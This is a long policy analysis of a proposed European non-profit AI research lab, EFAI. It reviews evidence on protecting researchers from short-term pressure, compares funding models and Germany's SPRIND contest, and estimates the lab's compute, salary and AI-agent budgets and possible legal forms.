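Based on the comparison, the investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. Their research topics also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new directions, which is closer to what EFAI wants than a higher paper count.

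They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. Azoulay and colleagues took these flops as a sign that the investigators were making riskier bets and were not simply rising stars. But flops rose by about as much as total output, so they made up roughly the same share of the investigators' papers as before, which weakens that inference. The near-doubling of top papers is more impressive, because higher output can't explain most of it. However, the institute also gave its investigators more money and prestige, and it had picked them for their promise.

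### When innovative firms join or leave the stock market

Companies offer a different test, because a stock market listing exposes managers to investors who follow results every quarter. In one survey that Manso cites, most financial executives said they would pass up a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. But firms that list also differ in other ways from firms that stay private, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading.

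Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared firms that went public with firms that applied to list but withdrew. His sample had about 1,800 innovative American firms, of which more than 300 withdrew. To deal with the remaining differences between the two groups, he used movements in the NASDAQ index just after each application. When the market falls, more firms withdraw, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their research. Almost a third of the withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 happened in 2000, the year the dot-com bubble burst, according to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013).

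Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* found that going public reduced the novelty of a firm's patents, as measured by citations, by about 40% over five years, but did not change the number of patents. NASDAQ movements outside the window in which firms decide whether to list had no effect on later innovation, which makes it less likely that market conditions affect research directly. The paper's 2011 draft put the decline at 50%, so the exact size depends somewhat on the data and method, but the direction seems fairly secure.

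The reason for the decline is less clear. Skilled inventors left after the listing, and those who stayed became less productive. Quarterly pressure may have caused some of the departures. But a listing also makes employees' shares much easier to sell, and an inventor who becomes rich may leave to start a company even if the shareholders are patient. The listed firms also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside, so they may have been switching from making inventions to buying them, as Arora and colleagues suspected many large companies had done.

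In a 2014 study, Xuan Tian and Tracy Yue Wang compared firms that had venture capital investors before going public. They measured an investor's tolerance for failure by how long it had kept funding ventures that eventually failed. Firms with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, as measured by patents and citations to them. Since the measure is based on an investor's failed ventures, a firm's own success can't inflate it. But the sample leaves out firms that never went public, including promising ones that might have survived with a more patient investor and bad ones that patient investors kept alive for too long. Tolerant investors may also be better at spotting inventive firms.

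A 2011 study of nearly 500 leveraged buyouts suggests that debt and a deadline do not always damage long-range research, which complicates the argument for insulation. In these deals, a private equity fund buys a company largely with borrowed money and usually plans to sell it within several years. Josh Lerner, Morten Sorensen and Per Strömberg found that the patents companies applied for after the buyout received more citations than their earlier ones, and that standard measures of how fundamental the patents were showed no significant change.

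A buyout frees many managers from quarterly reporting, so the result might support the case for insulation. But the funds replaced that pressure with considerable pressure of their own. The companies also concentrated their patents in areas that were already important to them, which looks more like exploiting known methods than exploring new ones. And private equity funds choose what they buy, so they may have picked companies whose research was about to improve. The study is good evidence that financial pressure need not ruin research, but it gives little reason to think that leaving the stock market makes research more fundamental.

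### The race to publish protein structures

Most of these studies can't observe how carefully researchers worked, so they use citations as a proxy for quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines structural biology, where quality can be measured directly. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps explain what the proteins do and how drugs might bind to them. They usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Rushing either the crystals or the model makes the result worse.

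Scientists deposit their protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on objective measures. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside for testing, and how many of the model's bond angles are physically implausible. The scores measure how well the scientist did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

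Hill and Stein began with a model of two scientists who may be working on the same problem and cannot see each other's progress. Each chooses how long to let the project mature. More time improves the work but increases the risk that the other publishes first. Important problems attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects and do lower-quality work on them than on any others.

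To test this, they took 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. They estimated each protein's scientific potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explained about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so they are a rough measure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, leaving aside for now structures from groups with little reason to race.

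High-potential proteins were nearly 4 percentage points more likely to have two teams racing, from a base of about 6%. Scientists finished the measured part of the work on these proteins about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it doesn't come only from careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins.

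Important proteins might be harder to work on, but when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, which predicts difficulty well, the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. Their better test uses structural-genomics groups, which were federally funded in the United States and set out to cover the whole range of protein shapes, including unpopular ones. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, against 83% for other scientists, so they had much less reason to care who came first.

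Structural-genomics groups and scientists with papers to publish did work of about the same quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, quality fell for both, but it fell about 0.4 standard deviations more for the scientists with papers to publish. Hill and Stein attribute this extra decline to competition, and they consider the estimate cautious because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too. The structural-genomics groups also took slightly longer over proteins with higher potential, while the other scientists took less time over them.

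The protected scientists deposited a structure about seven months after collecting the X-ray data, on average, while the others took about 20 months. Much of the difference probably comes from the time it takes to write a paper. A lab that doesn't need to write a paper about every result could therefore release careful work sooner, at least when the result is useful without a long explanation.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked 309 active structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied whether a competitor was likely. Respondents expected to spend 11 months on the project if a competitor was likely and 17 months if not. Those with a likely competitor planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, measured on an index, but the true effect could be larger because scientists may not like admitting that they would skip checks. Among 8,237 researchers in a wider range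 of fields, competition shortened the planned time in every field and lowered the quality index in nearly all of them. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

Correcting rushed work takes time and money. Later structures of the same proteins closed about three quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took three years on average and usually meant starting again with new crystals. Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The estimate is very rough, and the upper end counts every repeated structure, including some that scientists would surely have wanted to redo as equipment improved.

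The racing scientists in this study mostly worked at universities and other research institutions, not at companies under pressure to sell something, and they were competing for credit. In an earlier draft of a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein estimated that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention. If such a modest penalty is enough to make people hurry, researchers at a non-profit lab will race too if the lab hires ambitious people and leaves their careers dependent on being first.

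Structural biologists once limited competition through an informal custom. When one team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let that team work out the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. The director of an AI lab could enforce a similar rule among the lab's own teams, but not on Google or OpenAI.

The study is strong evidence that protection leads to more careful work, but much weaker evidence that it leads to bolder ideas. The structural-genomics groups studied neglected proteins, which had an average of about two earlier papers each, compared with nearly seven for the proteins other groups studied. But they did so because it was their assignment, not because freedom had made them curious. Their structures also became part of the archive on which DeepMind later trained AlphaFold, so some of this work may have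 been more useful than its citations suggest.

### Insulation, or the people and money that come with it

A lab that offers long, secure funding usually offers other attractive things too. It can choose from better applicants, spend more on each of them and lend them its reputation. Any of these could improve the research even if the security did nothing. The studies differ a good deal in how well they deal with this problem:

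| Study | Who decided which people or firms had protection | Money on the protected side | Prestige on the protected side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ederer and Manso | The experimenters | No research budgets involved | None |
| Azoulay and colleagues | The institute, by judging promise | More | Much more |
| Bernstein | Partly the stock market, by chance | Less from the listing | Probably less |
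| Tian and Wang | Investors and founders | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lerner and colleagues | Private equity funds | Unclear, with more debt | Probably little |
| Hill and Stein | Funders and the scientists themselves | Larger teams | Probably less |

The Howard Hughes comparison is the closest to what EFAI plans and the hardest to interpret. Selection alone could produce a very large effect, because a few scientists write a large share of the most-cited papers. Suppose one in ten scientists with good early records will go on to write five times as many top papers as each of the others. A committee that filled about 44% of its places with these people would get 96% more top papers than the average for the pool, without changing anyone's behaviour. Azoulay and colleagues matched the groups on their past records, but the committee also read proposals and talked to people in the field, and some of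 what it learned may not appear in any record. Selection seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the investigators' research subjects also changed, but the full 96% should not be credited to patient funding.

In Bernstein's study, the firms that completed their listing raised new capital and probably gained prestige, yet their inventions became less novel. Extra money therefore can't explain why the private firms did better, but their inventors' inability to sell shares might.

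In Hill and Stein's study, better equipment or more talented staff should have helped the structural-genomics groups on unimportant proteins too. Quality was about equal on those proteins, and a gap appeared only where there was more competition. The groups' equipment may still have helped most with difficult proteins, but the adjustment for size makes that less likely.

In a 2023 study, Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. The effects on their research plans were generally small, and most respondents would give up very little money for more time. Myers and Tham concluded that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for what the recipients then do. These were survey answers, and academics may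 not be good at predicting how five secure years would change them. Still, the result is evidence against expecting longer grants to make cautious researchers bolder.

It also suggests that the lab could succeed even if insulation doesn't make anyone more inclined to explore. If secure funding attracts people who already want to explore, the lab will do more exploratory research. Whether the world gets more of it depends on what those people would otherwise have done. A researcher who leaves a product team to work on a new architecture adds to the total, while one who would have studied the same architecture at a university adds only what the lab's larger computers make possible.

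On this evidence, insulation itself probably produces some of the benefit. The effect on careful work is the best supported. The effect on exploration is plausible, but the experimental support for it comes from a game. The Howard Hughes study comes closest to testing the effect on fundamental research in the strict sense, but it can't separate the effect of patience from the effects of good selection and a generous budget.

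### From biology benches to shared AI chips

An AI researcher with five years of secure funding may still have to ask for chips before starting an unusual experiment, whereas a biologist with the same contract can usually start right away because she has her own bench and assistants. If EFAI had 200 researchers and divided its reported 100 million GPU-hours a year equally among them, each would get 500,000, or about 57 chips running continuously. That is plenty for work on small models, but an experiment that needed 5 million GPU-hours would use up ten researchers' shares, so someone would have to approve it.

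An adapted version of Manso's model shows how much this matters. In the team of ten, the new method was worth trying at an initial chance of 0.125, because the explorer gave up only her own output. Suppose her experiment also uses two colleagues' computing time, so that they can do nothing in the first period. The team now gives up 1.5 expected successes instead of 0.5, so the new method needs an initial chance of 0.375, three times as high, even though the discovery is just as valuable as before.

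The possibility of losing chips later also deters novel research. Manso cites evidence from Amit Seru that managers inside conglomerates are more reluctant to invest in novel projects because headquarters may move their resources elsewhere. The smooth reallocation that CFG favours would create the same threat. One compromise would be to guarantee every team a modest allocation for several years and make teams compete only for large experiments. The guarantee would protect early work on new ideas, but not the later stage, when an idea has to be tested on a big model.

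AI research takes less patience than biology in one respect, because a researcher can often test an idea on a small model in days, whereas growing a good protein crystal can take many months of trial and error. If most bad ideas fail quickly, a year of protection may allow more exploration in AI than five years would in a biology lab. The exceptions are ideas that look poor on small models and work only on large ones. Testing them takes both patience and a lot of chips, and doing so would be the best reason for a lab like EFAI to exist.

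Hill and Stein say their findings should apply to other fields when researchers agree on which projects are important, researchers lose out if a rival finishes first, and quality comes more from steady effort than from lucky breakthroughs. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, since researchers measure progress on public benchmarks and developers with a second-best model lose customers. The third holds for some work, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour or checking that a result holds on other data, but probably not for inventing a successor to the transformer. Six more months might make an evaluation much more reliable but not help a researcher who is still waiting for a good idea.

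Rushed work also varies in how hard it is to fix. An error in the data or design of a large model can force a lab to train it again, much as a poor crystal forces a biologist to grow another. Other faults are easy to fix with a little more training, and outsiders can do some of the repairs if the lab releases open weights. In those cases, a quick and imperfect release may serve science well.

If Anthropic completes its plan to sell shares to the public, it will soon provide a direct test in AI of the findings on listed companies. Bernstein's results suggest that senior researchers would leave and that those who remain would do less original work. The effect could be smaller at Anthropic because it was already under heavy commercial pressure as a private company, and patents would measure it poorly because AI labs keep many of their best methods secret. EFAI will have no shares to list, so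 its researchers can't suddenly become rich by staying, but they could by leaving to found a spin-out, and secure funding would do little to stop them.

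## How the lab is paid for and what its budget buys

A lab can protect its researchers from the cost of early failure only if someone else agrees to bear it. Funders of high-risk research have several ways of dividing that cost among taxpayers, donors, investors and researchers, and EFAI could combine some of them.

### Who pays when research fails

Under core funding, the government or donor accepts that much of the work may lead nowhere, and researchers are usually safe while the funding lasts. Companies seldom pay for research this way because it gives them little say over the topics. When they do, they usually hope to see results early and have a chance to hire the researchers.

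The ARPA model gives more power to individuals. It is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US government founded in 1958 and now calls DARPA. The agency hires programme managers for a few years and gives each of them a budget. They pick projects at universities and companies, and stop those that miss their milestones. A single manager can back an idea that a committee would reject. Britain's version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a £42 million programme that aims to make AI computing hardware at least a thousand times cheaper. Taxpayers bear the financial risk, but researchers' funding is secure only until the next milestone. Companies that take part get paid contracts and usually keep rights to what they develop.

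EFAI could use this model internally to allocate its chips. A programme manager who controlled 10 million GPU-hours a year could approve an unusual experiment that needed 5 million without going to a committee. But a team's security would then depend on a manager who leaves after a few years and whose successor may have other interests.

A focused research organisation is a non-profit start-up with one technical goal and a planned end, typically after about five years. The Lean FRO, for example, has developed Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, since 2023. Donors bear the risk and expect a public tool or dataset. Researchers know when the work will end but have no promise of a job afterwards, so this structure suits goals that a team can describe in advance. EFAI's five-year pledge gives it a similar lifespan, but its goal of finding a new architecture is much vaguer than building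 a particular tool.

An endowment offers the longest protection, because the donors give up the money at the start and cannot threaten to withdraw it. It is also very expensive. If EFAI invested €800 million and spent 4% of it a year, it would have an annual budget of €32 million. At that rate, an annual budget of €160 million would require €4 billion.

The private partners could provide some of this protection without giving more if they paid the whole €800 million on the first day. If the unspent money earned 5% a year, it would last almost six years instead of five. More importantly, a partner who disliked the second year's results could no longer stop the third year's payment. Libnanews describes the pledge as an "initial" commitment, which leaves room for more money later but also suggests that the partners will look at the results before deciding whether to give it.

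In a staged contest, a funder starts many teams on small sums and gives more to those that survive each review:

| Way of paying | Who bears most of the financial risk | How long researchers are safe | What private funders usually want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core funding | Taxpayers or a donor | Several years, often renewed | Early results and access to staff |
| ARPA model | Taxpayers | Until the next milestone | Contracts and rights to their own results |
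| Focused research organisation | Donors | About five years | A public tool or dataset |
| Endowment | Donors at first, then the institution | Indefinitely, if the investments hold up | Respect for the stated purpose |
| Staged contest | Taxpayers early, investors later | Until the next cut | Shares in the survivors |

### Germany's contest for new AI labs

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a staged contest with almost the same scientific aim as EFAI. The German government founded the agency in 2019 on the model of DARPA, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*. The agency announced the contest in *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025), saying it wanted at least three European frontier labs that run "real products at scale". So Germany is backing both a non-profit lab and a set of future companies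 to look for what comes after today's language models.

The contest, Next Frontier AI, lasts 24 months. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a presentation for applicants, sets out the stages:

| Stage | Length | Ends | Teams | Most each team can receive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 months | February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 8 months | October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
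| 3 | 9 months | July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

A team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million, and the whole contest costs about €125 million. In July 2026 a jury picked ten teams from five countries, after receiving applications from more than 30. All ten are still in the first stage, so there are no results yet.

To qualify, each team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement on one important measure, such as how much data a model needs (SPRIND, 2026). SPRIND excluded proposals that mainly involved building something bigger. Some teams are building models of the physical world for robots, and one approach is to train a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text or images.

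SPRIND also hopes that each winner will raise up to €1 billion. The Next Web points out that this money is not part of the contest's budget, so the winners will have to raise it from outside investors with SPRIND's help. Three rounds of €1 billion would come to 24 times the cost of the contest. Such rounds are conceivable, since three young European AI companies raised large sums in the months before the teams were announced: AMI Labs over $1 billion, Ineffable Intelligence $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence $650 million. But those companies had famous founders, and the contest's winners will be competing with them for investors.

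Taxpayers fund the riskiest stage, but most of the later gains will go to founders and investors because SPRIND takes no shares. The agency does this to leave founders in control while they prove their science. In return, it gets some protection for the public, including a limited right to make a team license results that the team fails to commercialise.

The contest protects researchers much less than a five-year pledge does. At each review the jury can tell a team to continue, change direction or stop. The option to change direction fits Manso's advice about timely feedback. One second-stage milestone is to have "validated or falsified" the team's main technical claims, so a clear negative result counts toward it. But only six teams can pass the first cut and three the second, so a team with an honest failure will probably lose its place to one with a modest success. In Ederer and Manso's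 lemonade game, the threat of an early ending removed most of the benefit of a scheme that otherwise encouraged exploration.

Commercial pressure also returns quickly. In the second stage, teams should hold serious talks with companies' research departments. By the third, they should have users testing their applications and records ready for large investors. A team that started in July 2026 therefore has less than two years before it is preparing something like a release.

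The argument for the contest is that it explores more ideas, even if each team explores less boldly. For the same €124.5 million, SPRIND could have funded only 4.7 teams for the full 24 months. Suppose one of the ten teams has the right idea, and nobody can tell which at the start. Without the cuts, that team would have a 47% chance of getting full funding. With cuts made at random, it would have a 30% chance of surviving both. So the contest finds the idea more often only if the jury keeps the right team more than about 69% of the time at each cut, compared with 60% and 50% by chance.

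That standard is fairly easy to meet if small experiments reveal which ideas are promising. It would be much harder to meet for an idea that looks poor until someone tries it on a large model, which a team with €3 million can't do. EFAI could take the opposite approach by running inexpensive internal contests for early ideas and reserving more time and large allocations of computing power for the few that need them.

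### €160 million a year

EFAI's private money comes to €160 million a year, or $184 million at $1.15 to the euro, the exchange rate used for all conversions below. Its cash for a year will therefore be about the same as Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $185 million. EFAI will still have more money in one year than SPRIND's contest will spend in two.

EFAI's split between public and private money resembles that of the EU's plan to build four or five AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. Euronews (2025) reported that private investors should provide about 70% of the funding for these and public sources 30%. But gigafactory investors can earn money by selling computing time. The European Commission (2025) also planned a fund with layers of different risk, in which the EU budget would reduce the risk for other investors. EFAI will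 pay no dividends, so public money can't make its partners' investment safer in the same way. If the partners expect some other return, the founders would do well to settle the terms before the first useful result appears.

The computing time may be worth more than the cash. Assuming a suitable chip rents for about €2 an hour, 100 million GPU-hours a year are worth €200 million, which would bring the lab's total resources to about €360 million a year. Because the states are supplying machines they already own or plan to build, this contribution is easier to approve politically than its value suggests. But most public supercomputers have other users, such as climate scientists and biologists, who will get less time if EFAI gets more.

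### What 100 million GPU-hours can train

The type of chip matters a great deal, but the launch reports don't identify it. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is a reasonable middle guess. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer uses chips of that generation, while Italy's Leonardo has older ones and Finland's LUMI uses chips from AMD.

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, using the 16-bit numbers common in training. Real training runs achieve only part of this, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% is a fairly typical figure. A year of EFAI's computing time would then provide

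10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Other chips would change the answer by a factor of two or three:

| Chip | Year of launch | Operations from 100 million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

The calculation also assumes that all the chips can work on the same model. Training needs very fast connections between them, so they usually have to be in one place or close together. If the hours are scattered across supercomputers in seven countries, the largest model EFAI can train will depend on its biggest single allocation.

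The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. EFAI would need three and a half years to perform that many, using all of its computing supply. Companies now publish very little about their training runs, so the size of the largest ones in late 2026 is uncertain. Epoch AI has found that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year over a long period. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would now use around 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and one would take EFAI almost 30 years.

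The gap in data centres is similar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) put Colossus 2, the largest in operation, at 946 megawatts. EFAI's 11,400 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and networking, would draw 16 megawatts, or one sixtieth as much. The difference in computing power is probably bigger, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

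EFAI could get more computing power from the gigafactories if the EU builds them. Each should have about 100,000 of the latest chips, roughly nine times EFAI's average, and CFG expected them to supply the lab's large-scale computing. If the public funders of a single gigafactory received 30% of its hours, in line with their share of the cost, they would have about 260 million GPU-hours a year. Giving those hours to EFAI would more than triple its supply. But the private investors would need paying customers for the rest, and governments have also promised access to start-ups and small companies.

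### Salaries and AI agents

EFAI could run short of money for people before it runs short of money for chips, which older plans for public AI labs concentrated on. In 2016, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no commercial arm, it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million. Pay has risen a lot since then. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Matching that for 200 researchers would cost EFAI €261 million a year, before salaries.

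EFAI won't have to match that pay for everyone. Some people accept less to work on their own ideas, to live in Europe, or because they have already made their money. Several founders in SPRIND's contest previously worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so some people will leave the leading companies for a small European team. But those founders own shares in what they build, and a non-profit has no shares to offer. SPRIND also paid for a bridging programme, partly to guard against "attrition of critical talent" during the few months before the contest began. If promising teams could lose key people that quickly, EFAI should probably make job offers well before it opens.

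The second cost is AI agents, which researchers at the leading labs now use to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. It estimated that when its agents received research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% of them. A lab without such tools would be at a serious disadvantage.

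For 200 researchers working 220 days a year, the same use would cost

200 × 220 × $2,400 = $106 million, or about €92 million.

This would take up 57% of EFAI's private money. The estimate is probably too high as a forecast, since OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and its researchers would use them less if it did. EFAI could also negotiate a discount. But the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users use, and they may account for much of the total.

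Three rough budgets show the choices. They allow €35 million a year for engineers, administration, data, security and buildings, which is a guess.

| Yearly cost | 200 researchers, OpenAI's level of AI use | 100 better-paid researchers, OpenAI's level of AI use | 200 researchers, a quarter of that use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost of employing a researcher | €300,000 | €600,000 | €300,000 |
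| Researchers | €60 million | €60 million | €60 million |
| AI agents | €92 million | €46 million | €23 million |
| Everything else | €35 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| Total | €187 million | €141 million | €118 million |

The first version costs €27 million more than the private partners provide. If the €200 million missing from the reported totals turns out to be public cash, it would add €40 million a year and cover the difference. The third version leaves €42 million, enough to rent another 21 million GPU-hours.

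The second version looks best for a lab that wants new ideas. The lab could pay a smaller group enough to attract some excellent people, and each would have twice as much computing time. This version would be harder to defend politically, because seven governments will each hope for jobs and a local office, and voters may not like salaries of several hundred thousand euros. The lab would also have fewer independent opinions about what to try.

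### Buying research tools from rivals

Most of the money for agents would go to the American companies that EFAI is supposed to make Europe less dependent on. These companies' terms have also long forbidden customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. A non-profit that studies architectures might not count as a competitor, but it might if it publishes a strong model for anyone to use. EFAI would need a clear agreement with the supplier before its researchers let an agent design experiments or write training data for such a model.

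Suppliers enforce these terms. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken them, but promised to keep allowing tests of safety and performance. A research lab that used a rival's model would also send its best unpublished ideas through the rival's computers every day. Contracts can restrict what the supplier keeps and reads, but EFAI would struggle to check that the supplier complied.

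The US government can also interrupt access to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A 19-day gap would be a nuisance for a lab with a second supplier, but it could halt much of the work at a lab that had built all its software around a single model, and a longer ban aimed at foreign customers would be worse.

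EFAI could protect itself by running open-weight models on its own chips, since nobody can withdraw a model the lab has already downloaded. The best of these are somewhat weaker than the leading commercial models, and most are Chinese, which some founding governments may not accept for sensitive work. Running them would also take computing time away from experiments. At €2 an hour, €92 million would buy 46 million GPU-hours, almost half of EFAI's supply, though the real figure should be well below that because list prices include the supplier's profit and research costs.

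The chips are mostly American designs, so open weights don't remove the dependence on the United States. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to many countries. Two of EFAI's seven founders, Luxembourg and Poland, were not among the close allies exempt from the limits. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, but the rule shows that European governments can't take the supply of new chips for granted. Chips already installed are fairly safe, which is one advantage of a contribution in kind over cash for renting from an American cloud company.

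### New architectures at moderate scale

Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. If EFAI spent half of its yearly computing on tests of new designs, leaving the rest for analysis, failed runs and agents, it could afford any one of these:

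| Size of each test | Example | GPU-hours per test | Tests per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² operations | 4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 70 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 700,000 | 70 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 200 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens | 7 million | 7 |

This is a lot of computing power for fundamental research. A team could try hundreds of variations of an architecture on small models, scale the best few to 70 billion parameters, and test one or two at close to the scale of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Very few universities could do the later steps. The lab could also study why training methods fail, or repeat an experiment enough times to be confident in the result.

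EFAI could not match the largest commercial models by using the same methods as the companies. CFG cites Epoch AI's estimate that from 2027, the year EFAI opens, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. *Building CERN for AI*, CFG's proposal for a larger European lab, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. EFAI's annual budget would be about one thirtieth of that lab's, even counting computing time valued at €200 million a year. The arguments for the larger lab, such as giving Europe a full substitute for American models, therefore don't apply to EFAI.

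Supporters can reply that costs keep falling and a good idea can be worth more than a large data centre. The history of the field offers some support for this. The larger of the two models in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer trained for three and a half days on eight chips. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which competed with much more expensive American models. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, excluding earlier experiments. EFAI could pay for 35 such runs a year.

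The general trend also helps the lab. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, in a little over three years, one year of EFAI's computing supply would be enough to match a run that takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations today. Prices for using models have fallen even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year, so running today's agents should soon take up much less of the budget.

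But falling costs help the companies too. In three years EFAI might be able to build a model like today's best, but the companies would have better ones by then, and some of the savings depend on methods they keep secret. If development costs grew 3.5-fold every year, as CFG says, a leading model would cost 525 times as much at the end of the five-year pledge as at the start. Nobody could afford that for long, so the growth will probably slow, but EFAI's budget would still have to grow to keep the gap from widening.

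A new idea offers more hope, and SPRIND has based its contest on finding one. The agency argues that a lab that copies the leaders will always be years behind, while a change of architecture gives newcomers a chance. Yet even the tenfold improvement that SPRIND asks for would leave EFAI with roughly a third of the effective computing power of today's largest training runs. And once a company learned of the idea, it could apply the same improvement to its own much larger data centres.

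That would be a failure only for a lab trying to win the race. Anthropic's spending on computing for research and new models is about 80 times the value of EFAI's chips, so it can repeat almost any small experiment EFAI thinks of. EFAI's budget is therefore best spent on research that companies have little reason to do, including work on designs that would take years to pay off and would make the companies' existing investments less valuable.

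## Legal form, control and protection against turning commercial

OpenAI, like EFAI, started as a non-profit, but its business now has investors who expect a return. Whether a lab changes in this way depends on who appoints its board, who can rewrite its statutes, and who can cut off its funding or computing time.

### What the non-distribution rule prevents

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained the purpose of the rule in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A donor who pays for food aid in a distant country can't check whether it arrives. A company could deliver less and keep the difference as profit, so the donor has good reason to distrust it. The managers of a non-profit could cheat too, but they have less to gain because they can't pay the surplus to themselves. The same argument applies to fundamental research, since even the researchers may not know for years whether the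 money was well spent.

The rule also has drawbacks. A non-profit can't raise money by selling shares, and its managers have less reason to keep expenses down. The limit on raising money matters more for a frontier AI lab, because costs in the field grow quickly.

Hansmann also distinguished non-profits controlled by their funders from those whose boards largely choose their own successors. A self-renewing board is freer to ignore its funders, but it is hard to remove if it performs badly. In both cases, funders can still threaten to withhold further funding.

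### Six possible legal forms

News reports of the launch leave EFAI's legal form open. The main candidates differ a good deal in how quickly the founders could set them up and who would control them:

| Form | Time to create | Who appoints the board | Pay | How to change or close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation or association | Days to about a year, depending on the country | Founders at first, then often the board itself or the members | Flexible, unless public funders set limits | A foundation usually needs an outside authority's consent; an association's members vote |
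| Limited company with a public-benefit purpose | Weeks to months | Shareholders | Flexible, but a state-owned company may need an exemption | Shareholders vote, by three quarters in Germany |
| EU joint undertaking | About ten months in a fast case | Members, under an EU regulation | EU staff rules in most cases | EU governments amend the regulation, which usually has an end date |
| European research infrastructure consortium | Often more than a year | An assembly of member states | Set by its own statutes and local law | Members vote; the Commission approves major changes |
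| Treaty organisation | Several years | Member governments | Its own salary scale | Governments amend the treaty or withdraw |
| US government-owned, contractor-operated lab | Months for a contract, longer for a new site | The contractor, with government influence | The contractor's, within what the government will reimburse | The government can replace the contractor and keep the lab |

CFG prefers a joint undertaking, a body that the EU creates by regulation for research partnerships with states and companies. It bases this preference on a legal comparison it commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit. A joint undertaking can take public and private money and admit countries outside the EU. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after it was proposed. But it then struggled to hire, and had only 36 staff after its 2023 recruitment drive. CFG blames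 unclear responsibilities and restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself.

A joint undertaking also need not be a non-profit. Its governing board can vote to distribute profits among the members, so the founders would have to write the non-distribution rule into the regulation. Since the governments of all EU member states adopt that regulation together, EFAI's seven founders could not set the terms alone.

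A research infrastructure consortium would give companies much less control. Only states and intergovernmental organisations can be members, and the consortium must do mainly non-economic work. EFAI's partners could fund one but not vote in it, which might make €800 million harder to raise.

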